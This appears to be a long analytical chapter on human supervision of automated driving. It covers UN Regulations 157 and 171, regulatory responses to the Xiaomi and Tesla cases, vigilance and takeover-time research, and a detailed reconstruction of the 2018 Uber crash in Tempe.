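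At motorway speed this is stricter than the 5 seconds in Regulation 171, even though a driver who is steering by hand will notice sooner if something goes wrong. But the distraction warning only warns, and the driver can switch it off for the rest of the trip. Under Regulation 171 the car must go on to stop itself, and the driver can't use the assistance without the monitoring.

### Level 3: when a person may stop watching

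UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. While the system is on, the person in the driver's seat must stay awake and available. The car checks for signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls, and it must issue a takeover request if it can't confirm that the person is available.

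Under Regulation 157, if nobody responds to a takeover request, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before beginning its emergency stop, except in cases such as a severe failure. The person is entitled to this time to get ready, whereas the time limits in Regulation 171 restrict how long a person may neglect a duty they already have.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the same distinction in general terms. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings so they can intervene immediately. A person who has to watch a feature is still the driver, but someone using a feature that does not need watching becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. Users-in-charge must still be fit to drive, and they have a driver's responsibilities again once the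 time allowed for a takeover runs out.

The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in terms likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely without monitoring. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

### China after the Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing three university students. Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic to the other side. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h with its Level 2 highway system on.

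According to the timeline Xiaomi published, the car warned the driver about distraction roughly 16 minutes before the crash and about having hands off the wheel roughly eight minutes before it. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. About a second later the driver took over, steering and braking. The car hit the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, two to four seconds after the obstacle warning. Its last confirmed speed was about 97 km/h.

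If the manufacturer's timeline is right, the driver responded to the alert quickly but still could not avoid the crash. Someone watching the road closely might have reacted to the roadworks before the car did, but the timeline does not show where the driver was looking.

The Chinese government responded within weeks. On 16 April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" to advertise driver assistance. It also barred them from using software updates to test and improve these systems on customers' cars without approval. In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which it proposed to bring in from 2027. The standard would require cars to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes.

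The restriction on updates addresses a problem that driver-monitoring rules do not cover. A company that sends unfinished software to customers to learn from the results is running a road trial with supervisors it has neither selected nor trained. But China has not kept such products out entirely. Claims Journal reported that Tesla began releasing its supervised system to some cars there on 4 December 2026.

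### California's case against Tesla's product names

California's DMV has no general power to set standards for Level 2 cars, but it licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state, and those companies are not allowed to use misleading advertising. In 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of breaking this rule with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla replied that it had always told drivers to supervise the car.

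After a hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge found against Tesla and proposed suspending its licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave the company time to comply before any suspension of sales. Tesla had by then added "(Supervised)" to the Full Self-Driving name. In February 2026 it stopped marketing the basic system in the United States as Autopilot (凤凰网科技, *特斯拉辅助驾驶发生致命事故 美监管机构宣布启动特别调查*, 2026, a Chinese report drawing on CNBC), and so avoided the suspension.

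Some evidence suggests that a system's name affects what drivers think they can safely do with it. In a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". No more than 33% thought so for any of the four rival names. But the survey measured only what people believed, and most of them had never used the product. The case took more than three years to get the name changed, and the change did not alter the monitoring in the cars or the system that owners had already learned to trust.

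### Is a road trial always stricter?

It seems natural for the law to be stricter about a prototype than about a finished product. The table compares the rules for a California trial with a safety operator to those for a customer's Level 2 car.

| | Trial in California | Customer's car in the US | Customer's car under UN Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Clean driving record and a permit for each operator | Ordinary licence | Ordinary licence |
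| Training | Company course with teaching behind the wheel; no minimum hours | None | None; free explanations from the manufacturer |
| Attention checks | None required | None required | Hands and eyes, with timed warnings |
| Reporting | Crashes, plus monthly data on mileage, hard braking and some takeovers | Certain crashes | Serious crashes, plus yearly data including emergency stops for unresponsive drivers |
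| Permission | State permit before the trial | None before sale | Approval before sale, after an audit and tests |
| After a lapse | Company decides what to do about the operator; DMV can restrict or suspend the trial | Whatever the manufacturer has built in; recall if NHTSA finds a defect | Warnings, then a stop; lockout after repeated stops; authority can order changes or withdraw approval in some cases |

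California's rules for trials are stricter on almost every point than the American rules for customers' cars, though neither set requires attention checks. In Arizona, however, a company can test with a licensed driver and no permit, so the law there requires little more for a trial than for a sale. Even in California, the trial rules don't apply when a company's employees test a new Level 2 feature.

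Trial rules are stricter than the rules for European customers' cars about who may supervise the system, but laxer about checking that the person is watching. A safety operator in California may legally supervise a prototype for hours with no camera on their face, whereas a customer in the Netherlands cannot use a Level 2 system approved under Regulation 171 without one. Many companies choose to monitor their operators anyway. A trial organiser could close most of this gap by fitting test cars with monitoring at least as strict as Regulation 171 requires and sending the warnings to a manager as well as the operator.

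European approval also requires more of the product than a California testing permit does. RDW spent more than 18 months examining Tesla's system, while the DMV mainly reviews what a company submits about its own. This difference is reasonable because trials are meant to find faults that a finished product should no longer have, but it is less reasonable if the product on sale is itself unfinished. According to Traficom, Tesla describes its supervised system as an early access feature that drivers must use with particular caution, which is close to what a safety operator does. Finland had let Tesla's own drivers test the system there for several years. In June 2026 Traficom was still undecided about letting the owners of some 6,500 cars use it, and wanted them to have more information before any approval.

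The customers also supervise far more driving than safety operators do. In the year to November 2025, companies testing in California drove about 8 million kilometres with an operator on board. The Dutch Teslas covered three times that distance in the first few months after approval. Even if their system was on for only half of that distance, untrained Dutch owners supervised more driving in those months than all of California's safety operators did in a year.

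## Judging how long a person can keep watch and how fast they can take over

Anyone who plans supervision has to make assumptions about how long a person can keep watch and how quickly they can take over. Psychologists have measured how well people keep watch since the 1940s, and over the past decade they have timed drivers' takeovers in more than a hundred experiments. The results give planners some usable figures, but some of the most quoted ones make supervision look easier than it is.

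### Watching for rare signals

Research on how long a person can keep watch began during the Second World War. British aircrews hunting German submarines in the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for hours and missed more and more signals as a flight went on, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

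In Mackworth's "clock test" (1948), people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps and reported each double jump. There were 12 of these every half hour. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter reviewing this research, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It has appeared in many experiments with different tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. An organiser who swaps operators every half hour will therefore still see most of the decline within each turn. Turns of 20 to 30 minutes are a reasonable starting point for a trial plan, but these experiments don't support two-hour turns.

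A 10% loss is modest, and part of it may reflect a greater reluctance to report signals rather than lower alertness. Researchers distinguish this reluctance from the ability to tell a signal from the background. In many experiments, that ability held steady while people became more reluctant to report signals, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were. A driver in this state sees the van ahead as well as before but needs stronger evidence to decide that something is wrong.

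People are worse at keeping watch when signals are faint or brief, when they cannot predict where or when one will come, and when a lot of irrelevant activity surrounds it. Busy roads are often unpredictable and full of irrelevant activity. Training can help, since people who practised with frequent signals later did better than others even when the signals became rare. This is a reason to start new operators on a simulator or a prototype that goes wrong often.

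### Relying on a machine that usually works

Unlike Mackworth's subjects, a supervisor has a machine to rely on. This brings a second problem, automation complacency, in which a person who has come to rely on the automation monitors it less well. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency's effect on performance.

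In one study, 40 people flew a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing the routine's failures. Their inattention seems to have come more from the routine's predictability than from its quality, since some of the constant routines were poor.

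When monitoring was the participants' only task, however, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. An organiser can apply this result by giving operators no other task. Uber's operators in 2018 also had to log events on a tablet, so they were in much the same position as the participants who missed failures. Customers aren't given a second task, but they can easily add one by picking up a phone.

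According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Ten years before that experiment, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that such problems follow from the way engineers divide work between people and machines. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

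Her argument starts with a designer who considers people unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The tasks that the designer cannot automate go to the operator, who must check that the machine is working and take over when it is not.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades from disuse while the machine is in control. It also requires a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, whereas someone who suddenly takes over from a machine must act on very little information. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong, so they call for more skill than usual.

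Bainbridge inferred from Mackworth's work that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to monitor the machine, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator will also have trouble judging those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

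Parts of the argument are too strong for cars. Bainbridge called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible", and a 10% decline in half an hour falls well short of that. Most drivers still drive by hand some of the time, so their skills do not fade as a plant operator's might. They can judge whether a car is about to hit a van far more easily than an operator can judge a chemical process.

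Drivers have much less time to react than pilots. When something appears in front of a car, "you have one second," the psychologist Stephen Casner told Scientific American. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response was adequate. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. By that standard, a Level 2 car would need automatic emergency braking that works at every speed at which the car steers itself. Ford did not expect current systems to do this.

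### Where drivers look when the car steers

Studies of drivers in ordinary traffic suggest that they look away more when the car is steering. Morando and colleagues (2021) modelled where Tesla drivers looked just before and after they chose to switch Autopilot off, using 290 such moments. The data came from recordings of about 500,000 miles of driving, which Electrek describes as video of Model S and Model X owners. According to InsideEVs, drivers looked off the road more and made fewer driving-related glances with Autopilot on. The study covers only the periods around takeovers that drivers chose to make, so it cannot show what happens when a driver should take over and does not.

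Drivers' habits also change as they use a system. In a trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, which Reagan and colleagues published in 2021, 20 volunteers drove cars with different assistance features for a month. Ten of them had a Volvo with a Level 2 system. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to have both hands off the wheel or to be doing something else, such as using a phone, while the system was on. The group was small, but the result fits the laboratory work on complacency. A test of new users will therefore probably overstate how well they supervise later on.

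Looking away is only part of the problem. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 48 regular drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drove through a town at 30 mph four times, twice manually and twice with hands-off Level 2, for about nine minutes each time. About once a minute, a pedestrian or an oncoming car became a hazard or looked as if it might. The researchers told the drivers that the system could not detect or respond to any of these hazards.

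The drivers first looked at the hazards about equally early in both modes, and with the automation on they saw one of them earlier. But they acted later in all three situations that required action:

| Hazard | First action when driving by hand | First action with Level 2 on | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before the hazard developed | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
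| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

Someone driving by hand slows down when a pedestrian walks towards the kerb, while a supervisor tends to wait and see. At 30 mph, the car travels more than 13 metres during each second of delay. These drivers were fresh, knew that the car would not help and met a possible hazard every minute, so neither a long watch nor a false belief about what the system would do easily explains the delay, and short shifts will not remove it.

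On longer drives, drivers' ability to stay alert also declines over time, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute simulated drive. Overall, the drivers did about as well with Level 2 automation as without it, but their performance declined more steeply with it on. As the drive went on, they raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless events.

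### Crashing with eyes on the road

The most important experiments for anyone who relies on a camera to check drivers' attention took place on a Swedish test track. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues recruited 106 Volvo employees, none of whom were test drivers or worked on automation. Each sat at the wheel for 30 minutes while the car drove itself almost perfectly, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved to reveal either a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

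In the first experiment, 30 people received only a short instruction to supervise, with no reminders, and the car braked by itself. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds at least once. The longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds, and one person was asleep when the balloon car appeared.

The other 76 people took part in two experiments in which the car did not brake. They received reminders when they looked away too long. The reminders largely worked, and in the second experiment nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. Participants in the third experiment also had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom, which covered the system's limits and a scenario in which the car fails to detect an obstacle. Half of them had to keep their hands on the wheel.

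Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object. Neither training nor holding the wheel prevented this. Of the 30 people who had to hold the wheel, 9 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who had the same training but didn't have to hold it, a difference that means little in groups this small.

Of the 21 people who crashed, 15 appear to have kept their eyes on the road throughout the final five seconds, judging by Victor and colleagues' figures. A camera would have classed them as attentive. Many said afterwards that they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not. In terms of the five steps described earlier, they watched and often noticed, but failed to understand or decide in time.

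Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reanalysed the 76 drives. Everyone who crashed reported high trust in the car, and 95% of them had expected it to act. Some hit the object without ever putting their hands on the wheel. The link with trust is probably real but may be weaker than it looks, because the drivers rated their trust after the event. A driver who has just had to steer round a garbage bag is likely to rate the car lower than they would have a minute earlier.

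Gaze can still help identify drivers at risk of crashing. In the third experiment, 6 of the 16 people who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis of the preceding half hour, in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. A camera that records gaze throughout the drive may therefore identify some risky supervisors whom a check at a single moment would miss, but the 70% figure is not enough to estimate how many safe drivers such a camera would also flag.

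The test track may also have affected the crash rate. Participants knew they were in a study, with a safety driver in the back seat, and some said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Nobody faced the same obstacle while driving manually, so it is unclear how many ordinary drivers would have hit it with three seconds' notice. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how many drivers would crash on a highway. But the experiments show that a person can look at a hazard, with their hands on the wheel and recent training, and still rely on the car to avoid it.

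A gaze check should therefore be one of several checks. An organiser can stage an unannounced failure on a closed track and record whether each operator steps in. Keeping their hands on the wheel may still help operators who do decide to act. Lee and colleagues cite a recent study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than off it.

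### Takeover times, with and without an alarm

Planners often use a single average for the time a person needs to act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all of them in simulators. Take-over time was measured from an alarm or a critical event on the road to the moment the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 85 metres.

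Average takeover times for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Takeover time depends on how urgent the situation seems as well as how fast a person can move.

Comparisons within the same study are more useful to a planner:

| Condition | Average effect on takeover time |
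|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover in an experiment, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Alarm by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |
| Any takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |

The 2.72 seconds is also an average of averages, so a plan built on it would leave many people too little time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, pointed out that individuals could take much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers. The analysis behind the average covers when people took over but not how well they then drove.

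In these studies, 486 of the 520 test conditions included a takeover request, an alarm telling the driver to take control. Such experiments understate how hard it is to take over when the system fails without warning.

Takeover time is measured from when the alarm sounds, so the person doesn't have to watch for the problem or notice it unaided. In a silent failure, it should be measured from when the car makes its mistake, and the person has to complete all five steps, including understanding and deciding, where the drivers in Victor's study failed.

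Average takeover times also tend to leave out people who never respond, because a driver who hits the bag without touching the brake has no takeover time to count. If 72 people out of 100 react in two seconds and 28 do not react at all, the mean takeover time still looks excellent at two seconds.

Finally, people in an experiment usually expect something to happen. Participants took over one second faster the second time than the first, but a customer may go for months without having to take over.

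When researchers varied only the alarm, participants took over about half a second faster with it. Across all the studies, however, the average takeover time was shorter without an alarm (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75), probably because the two groups of experiments differed in other ways. Studies without an alarm more often used Level 2 automation, where participants are supposed to be watching already, while studies with one more often gave participants something else to do.

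At highway speed, a one-second difference in reaction time can determine whether a car crashes. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph towards a stopped van 156 metres, or five seconds, ahead. An alarm sounds and the driver brakes after 2.72 seconds. That leaves 71 metres, and the car needs 70 to stop under hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, so it stops just short of the van. Without the alarm, the driver brakes one second later, with only 40 metres left, and the car hits the van at about 46 mph.

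### Evidence that drivers stay alert

The strongest evidence on the other side is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), in which Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT used video and vehicle data to study Tesla drivers who had Autopilot on for 34.8% of their miles. They reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and classed about 8,700 as "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash.

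The drivers acted in anticipation in 90.6% of these situations and responded promptly in another 4.5%, according to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot. The researchers put the rest under "other" and recorded no slow or missed responses. They concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning they could spot critical signals and judge when to hand control to the system and when to take it back.

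This evidence deserves weight because it covers thousands of events on real roads, whereas Victor's drivers each faced one obstacle on a test track. It also shows that a driver can look away more often, as Morando and colleagues found using MIT recordings, and still take over in time.

But the researchers chose events in a way that favours the drivers. They looked at occasions when Autopilot disengaged, which would exclude any case where a driver failed to notice a hazard, left Autopilot on and did not crash. The data also included no crashes. The finding of no missed responses is therefore weaker than it seems.

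The choice of drivers may also have helped. In *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*, a critical article in The Drive, Edward Niedermeyer points out that the researchers recruited many owners through online forums and word of mouth. These owners may be unusually keen to show that the system is safe. Others drove MIT's cars after having their records checked and receiving more training than a customer gets. Niedermeyer discloses a past dispute with Fridman, but these criticisms rest on the study's own description of its methods. The researchers also cautioned that their drivers were tech-savvy and that habits might change over longer periods.

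The MIT researchers also suggested that Autopilot's imperfections may have helped to keep drivers alert. The drivers covered 323,384 miles in total, so they met a tricky situation roughly every 10 to 15 miles on Autopilot. People in laboratory studies watch well when signals are frequent, so the MIT result is to be expected. It is good evidence about supervising a system that often needs help, but weak evidence about supervising one that rarely does.

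None of these experiments tested professional safety operators, so any conclusion about them is indirect. Unlike customers, operators work under a company's management, and an early prototype gives them plenty to do. But the wartime radar observers were also trained and motivated. The evidence therefore gives no reason to assume that paying people to watch will keep them watching, and a company that wants to know whether it does should test its own operators.

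### What happens as the automation improves

If a car needs a human to take over once every 10,000 miles and averages 30 mph, its supervisor will watch for about 333 hours between takeovers. Mackworth's subjects had 24 signals an hour, which is about 8,000 times as often.

The table shows how the wait grows for a customer who uses the system for an hour every day and for a safety operator who watches for six hours a day, 230 days a year.

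| Average distance between needed takeovers | Hours of watching | Customer's wait | Operator's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 0.33 | 20 minutes of driving | 20 minutes of driving |
| 1,000 miles | 33 | About a month | Six working days |
| 10,000 miles | 333 | 11 months | Three months |
| 100,000 miles | 3,333 | 9 years | 2.4 years |
| 1,000,000 miles | 33,333 | 91 years | 24 years |

These are averages, and some people would wait much longer. If a takeover is needed once in 100,000 miles and the events are independent, about two in three operators will go a year without needing to take over.

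A manager may not notice this. A hundred cars each driving six hours a day cover 18,000 miles a day, so at that rate the company would record a needed takeover about once a week. A manager reading the weekly reports could think operators are getting regular practice, when most have had none all year.

Better automation can even make supervised driving more dangerous for a while, because the number of uncaught failures depends on both how often the car fails and how often the supervisor misses it. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses 2% of them, leaving 20 uncaught failures per million miles. The company then improves the car tenfold, so that it needs a takeover every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor relaxes and misses 28%, the share who crashed on the Swedish track. Uncaught failures rise to 28 per million miles.

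The 2% is invented and the 28% comes from an artificial test, so the example shows only what could happen. A tenfold improvement in the car reduces uncaught failures only if the supervisor's miss rate rises less than tenfold. Once failures are rare enough, a higher miss rate can no longer cancel out the improvement. If the car needed help only once in 100,000 miles, there would be at most 10 uncaught failures per million miles, even if the supervisor missed every one.

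## Running a trial with a safety operator: the Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show streaming on her phone. The NTSB obtained the car's data, video of Vasquez at the wheel and many of Uber's internal records, so the crash is an unusually well-documented example of how a supervised trial can fail.

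The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, since Vasquez last took over.

### What the software did in the last 5.6 seconds

Uber's system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classed each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its previous positions and the usual goal of that type of object. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane. The system assigned no goal to "other" objects, so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no set goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could use their movements to predict that they would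 cross if it kept classing them as pedestrians.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it also discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's class. When someone walks steadily across several lanes, her past positions make her next few steps easy to predict. But each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it lost those positions and treated her as a new object.

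| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
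| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system detects an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

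The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed a little, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. Whenever the system kept her in one object class long enough to predict a path, that path ran along the lane beside the car, not across it. The system detected the danger only when she was already in front of the car.

Even then the car did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real, or until the operator took over. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

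The operator got no alert when this one-second delay began. When it ended, the system braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. Uber relied on the operator to handle crashes the software could not prevent, but the first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. By then the system had been failing for 5.4 seconds without alerting the operator.

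Besides the one-second delay, the car had a limit of 5 metres per second cubed on how abruptly the brakes could come on. Reaching full permitted braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 remained before impact. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Also raising the limit to 20, as Uber later did, would have cut the impact speed to about 24 mph. The more serious fault was that the software took more than four seconds to work out where she was going.

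Uber had changed all of this by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. The system now kept an object's past positions when its class changed, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, and braked immediately in an emergency. Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But the engineers already knew about this crash when they changed the software, so the result shows that they fixed this fault but reveals little about how the car would handle a situation they had not anticipated.

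### Where the operator was looking

The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads that night. Vasquez spent 34% of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. Records from the streaming service show that the programme played from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip, including the crash at 9:58.

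The operator's longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car to travel a third of a mile at the 45 mph speed limit. It happened on the previous lap, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, or about once every eight seconds. Her final glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

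Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that operators used to log events, and that her personal phone was in her purse. Data from the tablet show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

The last time the operator took control of the car, she did so three seconds after the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging. She then logged the event and switched the system back on. The television programme she was streaming had already been playing for more than 20 minutes, but a manager who judged operators by how they responded to alerts would have found nothing wrong with her work.

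The operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Uber required a break only after 4.5 hours of continuous driving, which is far too long, but a much stricter limit would not have prevented this crash.

### How much time an attentive operator had

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it covers while braking:

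$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. The Uber car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second. Tempe police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which is 29.6 feet per second squared. The braking part of the formula comes to about 70 feet. The NTSB puts the time needed to stop at 2.1 seconds. Each second of reaction time adds another 64.5 feet.

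The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start braking. The 4-second estimate starts when the system first detected her, 350 feet away. The 2-second estimate starts 1.7 seconds later, when the car came out of a bend, because drivers in a bend do not usually look outside their own lane. Both estimates end about two seconds before impact, which the NTSB treated as the last moment to start braking.

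The formula gives a later moment for braking than the NTSB's figure. At 44 mph the car covers 70 feet in 1.1 seconds, so a driver who braked fully 1.1 seconds before impact would have stopped just short of Herzberg. The NTSB's figure matches the time the car needs to stop, so the NTSB seems to have assumed that the car had to be stationary by the moment it actually hit her. That is stricter than necessary, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot, but it leaves a useful margin. A driver who starts braking two seconds before impact has nearly 130 feet in which to stop, so braking at about 0.5 g is enough.

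The answer also depends on when a driver could first have seen Herzberg. Phoenix New Times reported that police estimated from lighting and road tests that 85% of motorists would have seen her from 143 feet away, much closer than either of the NTSB's starting points.

| Where the driver first sees her | Distance | Time to start braking, by the formula | Time to start braking, by the NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
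| Where the system detected her | 350 feet | 4.3 s | 3.5 s |
| Where the road straightens | 243 feet | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Where police estimated most drivers would see her | 143 feet | 1.1 s | Not calculated |

The police calculated that an attentive operator would have stopped 42.6 feet short of Herzberg, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). If the 143 feet had to cover the operator's reaction as well as the braking, the police figure allows only about half a second to react, which is very fast. The car would have stopped 8 feet short with a one-second reaction, but would have hit Herzberg at about 26 mph if the reaction had taken 1.5 seconds.

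I think the police distance is probably too cautious. The car's forward-facing video shows Herzberg only in the last two seconds, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggests. In one test, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph spotted a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet. He knew what to look for and was barely moving, so 637 feet overstates how far away a driver would spot someone on a normal drive.

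Even so, the operator had less margin than "2 to 4 seconds" suggests. The average takeover time across the experiments discussed earlier was 2.72 seconds, which would use up all of the 2.7 seconds in the middle row. An operator watching the road with a foot above the brake should be faster, since many people in those experiments were busy with something else.

Slowing the car without stopping it completely might also have given Herzberg time to get clear, because she was walking towards its passenger side and the damage to its front was slightly towards that side. The evidence supports the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

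Vasquez looked up about one second before the crash, when the car was some 60 feet from Herzberg. If she had braked fully half a second later, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph.

### Removing the second operator

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other logged events on a laptop and, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, called out road signs and spoke to the base. That autumn Uber combined the two jobs. It said a new tablet made logging simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change let it run more cars. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October, about five months before the crash.

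The extra work of logging played no direct part in the crash, because Vasquez wasn't using the tablet. The lack of a colleague probably mattered more. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and few people would watch television at the wheel with a co-worker beside them.

Uber also lost a way of finding out about such behaviour. It had encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, but an operator working alone had no colleague in the car to report her.

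After the crash, Uber went back to putting two people in each car, whom it called "mission specialists". The one at the wheel had only to watch the road and take over when necessary. The other did the logging and watched the road as a backup.

### Switching off Volvo's emergency braking

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module could not prioritize between commands if both systems sent them.

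Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 of the 20 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. It usually missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

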